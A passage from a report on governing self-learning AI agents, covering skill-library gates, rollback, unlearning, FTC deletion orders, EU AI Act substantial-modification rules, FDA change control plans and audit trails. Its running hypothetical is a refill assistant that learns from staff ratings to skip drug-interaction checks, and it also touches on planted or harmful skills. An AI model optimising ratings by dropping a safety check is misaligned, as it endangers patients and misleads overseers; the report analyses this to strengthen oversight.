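No version switched off retirement or the limit entirely, so the experiment doesn't show how much either contributes. Another system, AutoRefine, provides better evidence on this. Li reports that without regular merging and pruning, its pass rate on a travel-planning test fell from 35.6 to 31.1 per cent and its library grew to several times the size.

The score is also a doubtful measure of whether a skill helps, because it counts successes and failures when the agent uses the skill but does not compare them with results without it. A skill that raised success on very hard problems from 25 to 40 per cent would score −0.20 and face retirement, while one that lowered success on easy problems from 95 to 70 per cent would score +0.40 and stay. The paper includes a proof that performance can't fall more than 0.35 below the level without skills, but the proof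 treats the score as if it measured the difference a skill makes. The limit would mean little in this experiment anyway, since the pass rate started at 0.258 and could not fall by 0.35.

Waiting for 100 trials before reviewing a shortcut for removal is fine for programming exercises, but in the clinic it could mean 100 refills without a drug interaction check.

### When a useful lesson is also a harmful one

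Even then, the system would probably keep the shortcut. It produced a finished request and a top rating nearly every time, so its score would be close to +1. If the memory were full, the shortcut could push out a slower and safer lesson.

Gates that test for usefulness generally do not detect whether a proper check was skipped. *Skill-V* (2026) treats each skill as a versioned "contract" that later results can prove wrong, which is an improvement on an unexamined note. But it scores each task as a single 0 or 1. A refill would count as 1 whether or not it was approved after a proper check, unless someone had built the check into the definition of success.

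Screening for malicious skills is not enough either, because a skill can contain no attack and work exactly as intended but still help someone do harm. Li describes a study that classed 4,858 of the 98,440 skills it collected as harmful in this way. In another study Li covers, 57.3 per cent of 75 medical research skills fell short of the standard for even a limited release. The results of that study's automated audit agreed only moderately with experts' judgments, scoring 0.449 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

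A gate therefore needs a separate test for harm that includes cases where the fast answer is wrong. For the refill assistant, these would be urgent requests from patients whose medicines interact. The test may reduce performance somewhat, as it did in Mao and colleagues' experiments with SafeEvolve, so a provider has a commercial reason to make it lenient.

### Writing down what the system is rewarded for

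All of these gates depend on somebody's idea of success, and it's often hard to find out whose. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) proposed Reward Reports as one way to record that idea in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. A Reward Report describes the goal the system is learning to meet, whereas other common documents describe a trained model or a dataset. The system's designers start the report before release and keep updating it afterwards.

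It has six parts:

- **System details:** who is developing the system, when it runs and whom to contact.
- **Optimisation intent:** the goal, the measures of performance and oversight, and known ways of failing.
- **Institutional interface:** the agencies and other people involved, and how someone affected can seek a remedy.
- **Implementation:** the reward, the data and the limitations.
- **Evaluation:** the tests and the standards the system must meet.
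- **System maintenance:** how often to review the report, what events require an update, and a log of changes.

The template in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also has designers justify learning from data rather than using a fixed model or rules written by hand. Gilbert and colleagues also want designers to record the measures they considered and rejected, which would help an injured patient. If the refill assistant's report showed that the provider had considered rewarding completed interaction checks but chose staff ratings alone, the provider could hardly claim that it had never thought of the issue.

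The refill assistant doesn't strictly use reinforcement learning, since its model never changes, but *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) argues that the same form suits any system that takes in data from its surroundings to reach a goal its designers set. The assistant's report could list the share of refills with a completed interaction check as an oversight measure and require a review whenever that share falls.

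The published outline has no separate entry for who may approve a change to the goal. A provider should add one, because a log of changes is of limited use if nobody had clear authority to make them. Reward Reports also depend on designers being candid about their own product. They cover the goal, not the individual lessons the system learns. Gilbert and colleagues recommend making the reports part of outside oversight in safety-critical fields, which would encourage candour.

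### Taking a lesson out again

Rollback restores an earlier version of a system. It is easiest with stored lessons, because the provider can save a copy of the memory and put it back. Li describes a system that automatically reverses a change to its skills if success on three recent tasks drops by more than 20 per cent. Like the gates, this works only for harm that shows up as failure.

Restoring last month's memory also deletes every good lesson the assistant has learned since then. It doesn't remove copies of the bad lesson from other agents, and it can't undo a refill that a pharmacy has already dispensed. It also leaves the cause in place, so if clinic staff keep giving top ratings to fast refills, the assistant may well learn the same shortcut again. The provider should keep a sealed copy of the old memory, since the deleted lesson may be the best evidence of what went wrong.

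Removing a single lesson is more precise but less certain, because a system that merges and generalises its lessons may have several others with the same content. Deleting or retiring a skill also may not erase it. In *Selm* (2026), deleting a skill removes it from the active library. *EvoMoSkill* (2026) keeps retired skills as inactive drafts, which the system can revise and put forward again. That is reasonable for a skill that was merely unhelpful, but after an injury, a clinic would want to know that the skill could not return.

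If the lesson is in the model's weights, the provider can go back to a version saved before the problem, if it has one. Otherwise the surest method is to train a new model without the offending data. That is extremely expensive for a large language model, and the provider needs to know which data to leave out.

Machine unlearning means trying to remove the influence of particular data from a model without retraining it from scratch. In one approach, the developer splits the data into parts in advance and trains a separate model on each, so that a deletion means retraining only one of them. This reliably removes the data's influence, but it doesn't suit large language models, which developers usually train as a single model. The alternative is to adjust the trained model's weights until it behaves as if it had never seen the data. Testers can check this only with the questions they think to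 ask, and a little further training sometimes restores the supposedly lost knowledge.

Learned policies are especially hard to remove because unlearning usually starts from a list of things to forget. A lending model's tendency to refuse young applicants might come from thousands of past decisions that each look ordinary, and removing any one of them would change almost nothing.

### American orders to delete models

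The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered companies to delete models as well as the data behind them, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the first such order came in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, the political data company, and covered algorithms that "originated, in whole or in part" from data it had illegally collected from Facebook users. In a January 2021 settlement covering models or algorithms developed even partly from the affected data, the photo company Everalbum had to give up facial recognition technology that it had improved with improperly obtained photos. The lawyers Gesser, Rubin and Gressel quote a statement accompanying the case that called this "an important course correction", because earlier settlements had let companies keep such technology.

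A 2022 order concerned WW International, the weight-loss company, and its health app for children as young as eight. The government alleged that the company had collected children's data without their parents' consent, according to Akin Gump's *FTC Orders Company to Delete Algorithms* (2022). By July 2023, CyberScoop had counted five cases in all.

Hughes and Whitford (2026) have since suggested, in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, that the remedy might fall out of use. They reported that Commissioner Mark Meador told a conference on 30 March that such deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures". One commissioner's remark doesn't cancel the earlier orders or remove the Commission's powers, but a company deciding how carefully to track its training data now has less reason to fear losing a model.

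These orders would fit the refill assistant poorly in any case. In all three, the company had obtained or used people's data wrongly. The clinic's staff gave their ratings willingly, and the lesson was dangerous because of its content. It is also unclear whether a saved note would count as a "model or algorithm", although an order covering anything derived even partly from certain data could be read broadly enough to include one.

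Deletion may also harm the wrong party or miss part of the system. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2025), a law review article, points out that many companies control parts of an AI system and that data flows between them in complicated ways. An order against the assistant's provider might not reach lessons that a model developer had already used in training. It could also take a tool away from hundreds of clinics that depend on it and had done nothing wrong.

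### Corrective action and recall in the European Union

EU law focuses more on whether the product is safe and lawful now than on where its data came from. Under Article 20 of the EU AI Act, if the provider of a high-risk system has reason to think the system breaks the Act's requirements, it must immediately make the system comply, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate. It must also tell the deployers. If the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

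Withdrawal keeps a system from reaching new customers. Recall applies to systems that deployers already have, and the Act defines it to include taking a system out of service or disabling its use. A provider could therefore recall the refill assistant by switching it off remotely.

Deployers also have duties under Article 26. If the clinic has reason to think that using the assistant as instructed may create such a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authority. Under Article 79, a national authority that finds a risky system in breach of the Act can order correction, withdrawal or recall, and must set a deadline of at most 15 working days. For general-purpose models, such as the one the assistant is built on, Article 93 lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The duties in Articles 20 and 26 cover only high-risk systems,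 and the Act phases them in.

Recall works best when every copy of a product has the same fault. A system that learns separately at each clinic may be dangerous at one and safe at another. Deleting the shortcut at the clinic where the patient was injured might correct that copy, but the provider could not assume the others were safe, because they use the same rating system and some may have learned the same shortcut in different words. A proper correction would involve searching every clinic's memory and changing how the system turns ratings into lessons.

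### Can people review every lesson?

An obvious objection to human curation is that there are too many lessons to review. Li assumes an auditing system should be able to handle 100 to 1,000 edits a day. If each edit takes five minutes to review, 1,000 edits would require about 83 hours of work a day, or more than ten full-time reviewers. Reviewers would also tire. *Agent Governance for Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2026), a review that describes itself as an unfinished draft, warns that approval works less well when people face constant alerts or approve requests routinely.

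The objection is weaker than it looks, because most tasks an agent handles don't lead to a saved lesson. In the main *Library Drift* experiment, the system attempted problems about 10,000 times and produced about 140 skills, none longer than 1,500 characters. At five minutes each, one person could read them all in about 12 hours. A provider can also limit how fast the memory changes, so an agent doesn't have to make 1,000 edits a day to a clinic's procedures.

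Software can take over much of the routine work. *SkillOps* (2026) maintains a library with fixed rules and almost no calls to a language model. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that checks whether the outside services a skill relies on have changed. The tool raised no false alarms in 599 cases, and with the strongest model it found 76 per cent of known problems. But it looks for outdated skills, so it would have missed the refill shortcut, which would have been up to date. Security scanners are closer to what a clinic needs, though one that Li describes missed more than one in six of the vulnerable skills.

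A better objection is that a person can read every lesson and still miss the danger. The refill shortcut mentions the drug-interaction check, so a pharmacist reading it would notice the problem. But the agent might instead have saved "for urgent requests: open the record, confirm the dose, approve", which omits the check without mentioning it. Zhao and colleagues also found that a memory of harmless tasks can make an agent less safe even though no single entry is alarming. Reviewers would have to read the agent's memory and also watch how the agent uses it.

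It makes sense to sort lessons by what they could affect. Software can approve a lesson about the format of a letter, but a lesson that changes how the assistant approves medicines should wait for a clinician's review. The sorting can go wrong, so people should also check a random sample of the lessons that software has approved.

Some decisions should not be open to learning. *Agent Governance for Self-Evolving AI Agents* recommends keeping an agent's permissions outside anything the agent can edit, so that learning a new way to act never gives it permission to act that way. The clinic's ordering system could refuse any approval that lacks the result of an interaction check. That rule would have protected the patient whatever the assistant's memory contained, and a clinician would have had to review only one rule.

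## Legal limits on how a system may change after release

A provider and its customers can decide which lessons an assistant keeps, but for some products the law also limits how far a system may change once it is in use. Regulators usually check one version of a product before sale and assume that it will stay much the same. This works for products such as kettles, but the version of a learning system that injures someone may behave quite differently from the version that passed, even with the same name and underlying model.

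Under both European and American law, a developer describes the changes it expects, and the first assessment covers them too. Regulators could instead require a new approval after every change, but an assistant that saved a few lessons a week would then almost always be under assessment. A ban on learning after release would be simpler, but it would stop a system from adapting when its users or patients change.

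### The test for a substantial modification

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a conformity assessment before it goes on sale, to check that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, human oversight and accuracy. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including recruitment. Products that need an outside safety assessment under other EU laws, such as many medical devices, can also be high-risk. The refill assistant would probably fall into this group because it makes decisions about medicines.

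Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system modified in this way needs a new assessment, even if the same deployer keeps using it.

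The concept of a substantial change comes from older product law. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), Daniel Schnurr's paper for the Brussels think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), reduces the older test to a rule of thumb. A change is substantial if the original risk assessment did not cover it, it makes the product more dangerous or dangerous in a new way, and the product needs extra safeguards as a result. The provider does not have to repeat tests on parts of the product that the change does not affect.

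The definition covers a change to the "AI system" and does not mention model weights, so a stored lesson can count. The refill shortcut probably would, since the provider had not planned for it and it removed a safety check. But somebody has to notice a change before they can send the system for a new assessment, and nobody had read this lesson. The rule therefore works better for updates that an engineer decides to release than for those an assistant learns during use.

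### Learning that the provider planned for

Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, a change to a high-risk system that continues to learn is not a substantial modification if the provider determined the change at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Recital 128 adds that the provider must have assessed the change at that time. (Recitals guide the reading of an EU law but are not binding.) CERRE concludes that learning from users' feedback can qualify for this exemption if the results stay within the limits set in the risk assessment.

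A provider cannot list in advance everything its assistant will learn, so in practice it has to describe kinds of change and set limits on them. If the refill assistant's documentation states that it "may learn from staff ratings to handle requests more efficiently", the provider could argue that this covers the shortcut. Documentation that allowed the assistant to learn the wording of letters and the order in which it gathers information, but required an interaction check before every approval, would rule out that argument. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), the Act does not specify how detailed the description must be.

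The exemption removes only the need for a new assessment. The system must still meet the Act's requirements, and a provider that learns of a breach must still correct it.

One of those requirements, in Article 15, applies directly to systems that continue to learn. Providers must develop these systems to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and they must take measures against any such feedback loops. A loop of this kind could arise if a screening tool favoured younger applicants and the employer then retrained it on records of the people it had shortlisted. An amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), makes these loops easier to investigate by allowing deployers as well as providers to process sensitive personal data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain kinds of bias.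 Article 15 may not cover the loop at the clinic, which ran through staff ratings and did not involve bias in the usual sense.

### Who becomes the provider after a change

The European Commission's *Article 25* sets out who is responsible under the Act for a modified system. A deployer or other third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, with all of a provider's obligations. So does anyone who changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider is no longer the provider of that system, but it must help the new one. Since July 2026, the Article has specified that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider does not have to help if it clearly stated that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one.

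The 2026 amendment also introduced fines for breaching these cooperation duties. The maximum for that class of offence is 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue, according to *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025), an article by compliance professionals.

Article 25 assumes that some person or company makes the modification. If the clinic rewrites the refill assistant's instructions so that it can prescribe new medicines, the clinic has plainly done so. It is much harder to say who made the change when staff gave ratings, the provider's software turned them into a lesson, and nobody intended the result. Treating the clinic as the modifier would hand a provider's duties to an organisation that does not control the memory software, and would free the company that does. The better reading is that the company made the change, because it designed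 the way the assistant learns. No court can have settled the point, since Article 25 does not apply yet. (Whether a modification shifts the duty to pay compensation is a separate question under product liability law.)

CERRE points out that the Act does not seem to require someone who modifies a system to tell the original provider. A company could therefore lose its status as provider, and acquire duties to help the new provider, without knowing it.

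### CERRE's job-screening case

A retailer buys a system that ranks job applicants, which the vendor had assessed for entry-level retail roles. The retailer's human resources department later also uses it to evaluate staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. If the vendor's assessment did not anticipate these changes, CERRE considers them likely to be a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider.

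CERRE then describes four smaller changes and leaves the answer open for each. The last column of the table suggests what would decide it.

| Change | Who makes it | What the answer turns on |
|---|---|---|
| Using the system for every advertised job, with no new data or functions | Retailer | Whether the assessed purpose was recruitment in general or only entry-level retail work |
| Retraining on the latest twelve months of applications | Retailer | Whether the vendor planned for retraining and limited how far results could shift between demographic groups |
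| Changing the scoring weights and lowering the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's own settings | Retailer | Whether the vendor assessed the range of settings it offered |
| Replacing the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one | Vendor | Whether the plan covered a new model and the resulting change in accuracy |

The first change looks substantial on a plain reading, because the vendor had the system assessed for one kind of job. But the system is still used for recruitment, and CERRE wants guidance on how far a purpose can expand within a single listed use. The vendor must have expected customers to change the settings, but it may not have tested every combination.

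Retraining is the closest of the four to continual learning, and it raises the problem of small changes that add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vendor's plan allows accuracy for older applicants to fall by at most two percentage points, and that each monthly retraining lowers it by one point. If the retailer compares each new version only with the previous month's, every version passes, and accuracy falls by 12 points in a year. If the retailer instead compares each one with the version that the vendor originally assessed, the third retrained version fails.

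The original version is the better baseline, since both Article 3(23) and Article 43(4) refer to the initial assessment. CERRE suggests that the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees much of the Act, could consider checking periodically whether a series of minor updates has become a substantial modification. It adds that the benefit would have to justify the extra work for companies.

### A permitted update that disrupts another system

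In CERRE's hospital example, four AI systems from different vendors have each passed their own assessment and work acceptably alone. The first scores a surgical patient's risk of death or major complications. The second suggests more cautious anaesthetic doses for patients with high scores. The third monitors patients on the ward and uses the same score to set its alarms, making them less sensitive for low-risk patients so that staff do not face constant false alarms, and more sensitive for high-risk ones. The third system's estimates feed into the fourth, which helps to allocate beds and plan discharges.

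The vendor of the risk system recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. A plan declared in advance covers the update, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. But the anaesthesia and monitoring systems were designed around the old scores, and the monitoring system may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

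A more accurate risk score could do harm. Suppose the monitoring system uses more sensitive alarms for any patient whose risk is above 10 per cent. An elderly patient who used to score 12 per cent now scores 8, which is closer to the truth, and so gets the less sensitive alarms. The monitoring system's vendor chose the 10 per cent threshold by testing it against the old scores, and some patients who scored just above it may have needed closer monitoring. If the alarms then miss the early signs of a decline, the bed system may also receive an estimate that is too low.

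The Act only partly addresses this problem. Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after sale, including, where relevant, how they interact with other AI systems. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its components. But the vendors in the example may have no contract with one another, because the hospital connected their products. CERRE's *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) recommends passing information along existing contracts. Under that approach, the hospital could use its contract with each vendor to require advance notice of updates, then have the connected systems tested together before the new scores reached patients.

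### Why general-purpose agents do not fit the test

Deciding whether a modification is substantial requires comparing the changed system with an assessed version that had a stated purpose. A general-purpose assistant usually has no assessed version and no stated purpose. CERRE describes a company that licenses such an assistant for all its employees. If the company builds a tool on it that filters CVs, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system. If recruiters instead ask the assistant itself to summarise CVs, and some occasionally ask it to compare candidates, it is much less clear whether the company has become such a provider.

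These limits are even harder to apply to agents that plan and use tools, because such agents may take on high-risk work without anyone deploying them for it. This could happen gradually through a skill library. After a few requests to compare job candidates, an agent might save a procedure for ranking them and retrieve it whenever a recruiter mentions a vacancy. The company would then have something close to a recruitment system without anyone having decided to build one. Article 25 covers those who "modify the intended purpose" of a system, and CERRE considers it poorly suited to a purpose that emerges from the agent's own behaviour.

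The separate rules for general-purpose models do not fill this gap. Commission guidelines from 2025 presume that a company that modifies such a model becomes its provider if the modification uses at least a third of the computing power of the original training. Endal and colleagues point out that a modification can change a model's risks with far less computing power. Saving a lesson involves no training, so an agent could fill its memory for years without approaching the threshold. The threshold is only indicative, and the deciding factor is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk have changed significantly, but a stored lesson does not alter the model.

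Companies already rely on this distinction. Endal and colleagues describe Unique AI, a Swiss company that sells banks and insurers a platform for building AI agents. It regards itself as a distributor in most of its arrangements, partly because it adds instructions and retrieved documents without altering the underlying language model. This view may well be legally correct, but experiments with agent memory have shown that a system can become much less safe while its model stays the same. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that even when the model itself is modified, neither the Act nor the guidelines settle who must ensure compliance if the change is too small to create a new model.

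### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules, including Articles 15 and 25, will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

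Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The provider can keep selling new units of the same model. If a refill assistant went on sale in early 2028 and its software stayed the same, the provider could argue that the design had not changed, however many lessons the assistant had saved. A regulator could reply that a large enough change in behaviour is a change in design. The amendment does not address this question.

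The European Commission's *Article 96* requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification but sets no deadline for them. Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026) announced in January that the Commission would develop guidance on a range of practical issues during the year. In June, CERRE described the guidelines on substantial modification as still in preparation, and they do not appear to have been published by early December. Technical standards are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records only one published standard for the high-risk rules, on quality management.

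### Change control plans in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has more practical experience with planned changes. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the agency evaluates a device at one point in time and generally requires a new submission for later changes. A 2022 law lets manufacturers include a predetermined change control plan in their original application. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again.

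The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the agency's guidance for devices that use AI. A plan has three main parts:

- **Description of modifications:** the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- **Modification protocol:** how it will develop and test each change, with the acceptance criteria fixed in advance, as *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* (2026) explains.
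- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the changes.

Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, shows how a plan works. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (2026), the developers retrained the software and tested it on patients whose data they had not used for training. The new version had to meet the original device's overall targets for sensitivity (how well it detects the disease) and specificity (how well it rules the disease out). The developers also checked that it was not inferior to the previous version for subgroups of patients. Non-inferiority tests normally tolerate a small loss, so a long series of updates could in principle reduce performance for one subgroup while the overall figures stayed above target. A fixed minimum for each subgroup would prevent that.

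Fibresolve was a "locked" device, meaning that it did not learn while doctors used it and changed only when its developers released an update. *AEGIS* (2026), a proposal for governing medical AI that adapts, reports that devices on the market are generally locked after authorisation. There seems to be no clear public example of an authorised device that keeps learning in use. As of June 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no sign that the FDA had authorised any device based on generative AI, the kind of technology behind the refill assistant. A change control plan would not automatically permit learning in use. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* (2026) describes a plan as "not blanket permission for autonomous learning".

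Few manufacturers use the plans. Patryk Dabek and colleagues found them for only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 per cent, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). In 72 per cent of those plans, the researchers could find every element they looked for, namely the three main parts and a plan for notifying users. They called the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and could not identify its cause.

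### How broadly should a provider define permitted change?

The EU exemption gives providers a reason to describe permitted changes as broadly as they can. CERRE calls the scope of the first assessment a "strategic choice". A broad scope spares the provider repeated assessments and lets customers adjust the system with less risk of becoming providers themselves. Providers and customers therefore both gain from a broad description, while the people the system affects, such as job applicants and patients, have no say in it.

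Outside checks are weakest for the uses listed in Annex III. The 2026 amendment indicates that, of these uses, only biometric systems currently involve independent assessment bodies. The vendor of a job-screening system would assess its own product and would not need outside approval for its description of permitted changes before sale. In the United States, the FDA reviews a change control plan before the manufacturer can use it. The low uptake of these American plans is therefore not very reassuring, because it does not show how companies behave when they can set the limits themselves.

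Describing the changes broadly carries some risk for the provider. Recital 128 requires the provider to have assessed them in advance, and a wide range of behaviour takes more work to test than a narrow one. A phrase such as "the system may improve through use" determines almost nothing in advance, so an authority investigating an accident could refuse to accept it.

Very narrow limits also have drawbacks. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (2026) reports that the expense of reassessment often leads manufacturers to sell devices that never adapt, and these can become less accurate as patients and clinical practice change. The reform would bring change control plans into EU medical device law, but the plans would cover only changes that a manufacturer can anticipate. CERRE warns against a reading so strict that companies stop improving their products. The concern is real,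 although CERRE's preference for flexibility is not surprising, since Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that supported or gave input to its series of papers.

The best plans would probably allow flexibility in what a system learns as long as the results meet strict standards. If a provider sets minimum standards, tests every version against them, and records which version was in use, it does not need to predict everything the system will learn. It should also name the behaviour that learning may never change, such as the refill assistant's interaction check.

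## What records of learning must show

An audit trail is a set of records that lets an outsider reconstruct what a system did and what it had learned at the time. Ordinary logs record only what it did. For the refill that injured the patient, such a log might show that the assistant received an urgent request at 14:02, opened the patient's record, confirmed the dose and approved the refill a minute later. An investigator could see that the log contained no interaction check, but couldn't tell from it why the check was missing.

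### What a log of actions leaves out

When a system learns in place, its next action depends on its memory, the retrieval step and the model, so the investigator needs all three as they stood at 14:02. The memory as it stands a month later is a poor substitute, because the assistant may since have merged the shortcut into another lesson or dropped it to make room. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, warns that an audit can inspect only the current contents of a memory if the system did not record provenance as it went along. (Provenance is the recorded origin and later history of a stored lesson or model version.)

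Even a perfect copy of the memory from that afternoon would contain only the sentence about urgent requests, not where it came from or who let it in. The assistant would skip the check in the same way whether it had drawn the lesson from staff ratings, a clinic manager had typed it in, or an attacker had planted it. Different people would have to answer for the harm in each case.

An audit trail should also distinguish what influenced an action from what justified it. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a false memory can cause an action without justifying it. They want systems to link each memory to whatever created it and to its later revisions and uses.

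Keeping old versions of a text memory takes very little storage. Saving all the skills from the main *Library Drift* experiment every day for a year would require less than 80 megabytes. The model is harder to preserve. The assistant's provider can record the exact version, but if the model developer later retires it, nobody can run it again. A provider could ask for continued access in its contract with the developer.

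### A minimal record for one stored lesson

The table shows what a useful record of the refill shortcut might contain, with invented details.

| Field | Entry | What it tells an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier and exact text | Lesson 412: "Requests marked urgent go better without the drug-interaction check" | What the assistant had learned |
| Source episodes | Five urgent refills, 3 to 12 March, with links to their action logs | Whether the lesson matches what happened |
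| Feedback | Top ratings from three staff accounts | Who taught the assistant, perhaps unknowingly |
| Author | The assistant, with the versions of its model and instructions | Whether a person or the software wrote the lesson |
| Admission | Automatic, 12 March; passed screening for duplicates and malicious content; no human reviewer | Who could have stopped it |
| Later changes | None | Whether the lesson lost a condition in a merger |
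| Reach | This clinic only | Whether other customers are at risk |
| Uses | 61 requests, 13 March to 2 April, with the model version for each | Which actions the lesson may have affected |
| Removal | Provider withdrew it on 3 April and holds a sealed copy | When the danger ended and where the evidence is |

Besides helping the investigator, the list of uses would let the clinic contact the other 60 patients whose requests retrieved the lesson and run the missing checks. Without the list, the clinic would have to go through every urgent refill since March.

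The software around the model should fill in these fields, because a model asked where a lesson came from can name the wrong episodes. But software can record only that the receptionist gave a top rating, not what they meant by it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs are not enough where people and AI work together, since many failures come from confusion over roles and oversight. One simple remedy is to record the question that staff saw on the screen, since five stars could answer either "Was this request handled quickly?" or "Was this request handled safely?"

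A retrained model does not store what it learned as separate lessons that can be listed, so its record has to describe the training. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends giving each dataset and each training run a unique identifier, so that engineers can reconstruct how a model came about. An investigator can then see what went into the model, but working out which data caused a harmful tendency is a separate problem.

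### Five conditions for a usable audit

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, ask what must be true of a system before an audit of it can reach a defensible verdict. They write the verdict as

$$V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma)$$

where *s* is the action, *c* its context, ν whether it complied with a stated policy, *r* the responsible component or chain, and σ the protection on the records. ("Policy" here means a rule for the agent to follow, not a learned policy.) Each part needs its own condition:

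| Condition | Auditor's question | What the refill case requires |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The approval, with the medicine, the dose and each database query |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Any failed attempts, retries or human approvals along the way |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | An entry for the interaction check, even if it did not run |
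| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | The chain from the request through the assistant and the retrieved lesson to the ordering system |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Protection against later changes |

A long log can still fail the first condition. If it records that the assistant called a database but omits the query and the answer, nobody can reconstruct the call.

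Policy checkability is the condition most likely to cause trouble in the refill case. Nian and colleagues allow three answers to whether an action complied with a rule: yes, no and undecidable. They prove that if a rule depends on a field missing from every relevant entry, the answer is undecidable however many events the log contains. This matters for the clinic because the important event there is an omission. If the log has no entry for the interaction check, either the assistant skipped it or the logging software failed to record it. The clinic can tell these apart only if the software writes "check not run" whenever the assistant skips the check.

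For evidence integrity, the paper uses four levels. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries. Level 2 adds a hash chain:

$$h_i = H(e_i, h_{i-1})$$

Here *H* computes a short fingerprint from entry $e_i$ and the fingerprint before it, so changing one old entry invalidates every later fingerprint. At level 3, the system also signs its records digitally so outsiders can verify them. A provider that controls both the log and the signing key could still rewrite the whole chain and sign it again. Sending the latest fingerprint to the clinic each night would expose such a rewrite, but none of these protections ensures that an entry was true when it was recorded.

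The five conditions cover what an agent does and need some extension to cover what it learns. The paper's list of actions worth recording includes tool calls, file operations and approvals, but not memory changes as such. The paper also leaves open the minimum provenance that should be recorded for a skill. A provider could close most of this gap by treating every addition, merger and deletion in the memory as an action it must log.

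Nian and colleagues claim that no agent system can be accountable without being auditable. This is right if accountability means giving an explanation. But a court applying strict liability could make a provider pay without learning what was in the assistant's memory, provided the patient could link the injury to the product.

### What existing systems record

Few studies directly measure how auditable agents are. Nian and colleagues scanned six well-known open-source agent projects for security weaknesses and found 617, of which their tool classed 269 as critical. Nearly two-thirds involved tools that accepted unchecked input from the language model. The researchers use these findings only as indirect evidence about auditability, reasoning that a system with such basic security gaps is unlikely to keep trustworthy records. That is plausible, although the six include research projects whose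 developers may never have meant them for commercial use.

The same paper gives better evidence that good records add little delay. Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and produces signed, hash-chained records, added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond. It stopped all 48 attacks in a test set and wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls. But it recorded only the immediate source of each action, not the whole chain of delegation behind it.

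Reconstructing events without logs works much less well. One method hides a faint statistical signal in each agent's choice of words, so that an auditor with the key can tell which agent wrote each passage. In tests under ordinary conditions, it correctly attributed 82 to 87 per cent of the text. With all the agents' identifiers removed, its score for identifying agents was only 22 to 24 per cent, although other methods scored at most 4 per cent. Someone also has to install the signal beforehand, and it does not show what an agent had in memory.

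All three tools come from the researchers' own group, and they have not yet carried out a complete audit of a deployed system.

Wang and colleagues found that every memory system they reviewed supported writing and retrieving memories, but none fully supported handling conflicts between memories or checking them against evidence. The better-performing tools monitor the memory from outside and track its influence during a single run, but their results do not persist after the session. For the refill assistant, such a tool might show that a lesson influenced the approval in April, but not how the assistant had acquired that lesson in March.

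In *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) surveyed 370 executives involved in AI governance, and 76.1 per cent rated audit trails of an agent's logic and sources as critical or highly critical. Both work for Credo AI, which sells governance software and so gains from demand for such records. Experts they interviewed often preferred traces of an agent's reasoning to plain logs. These traces help find faults, but a model's stated reasons can mislead.

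### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

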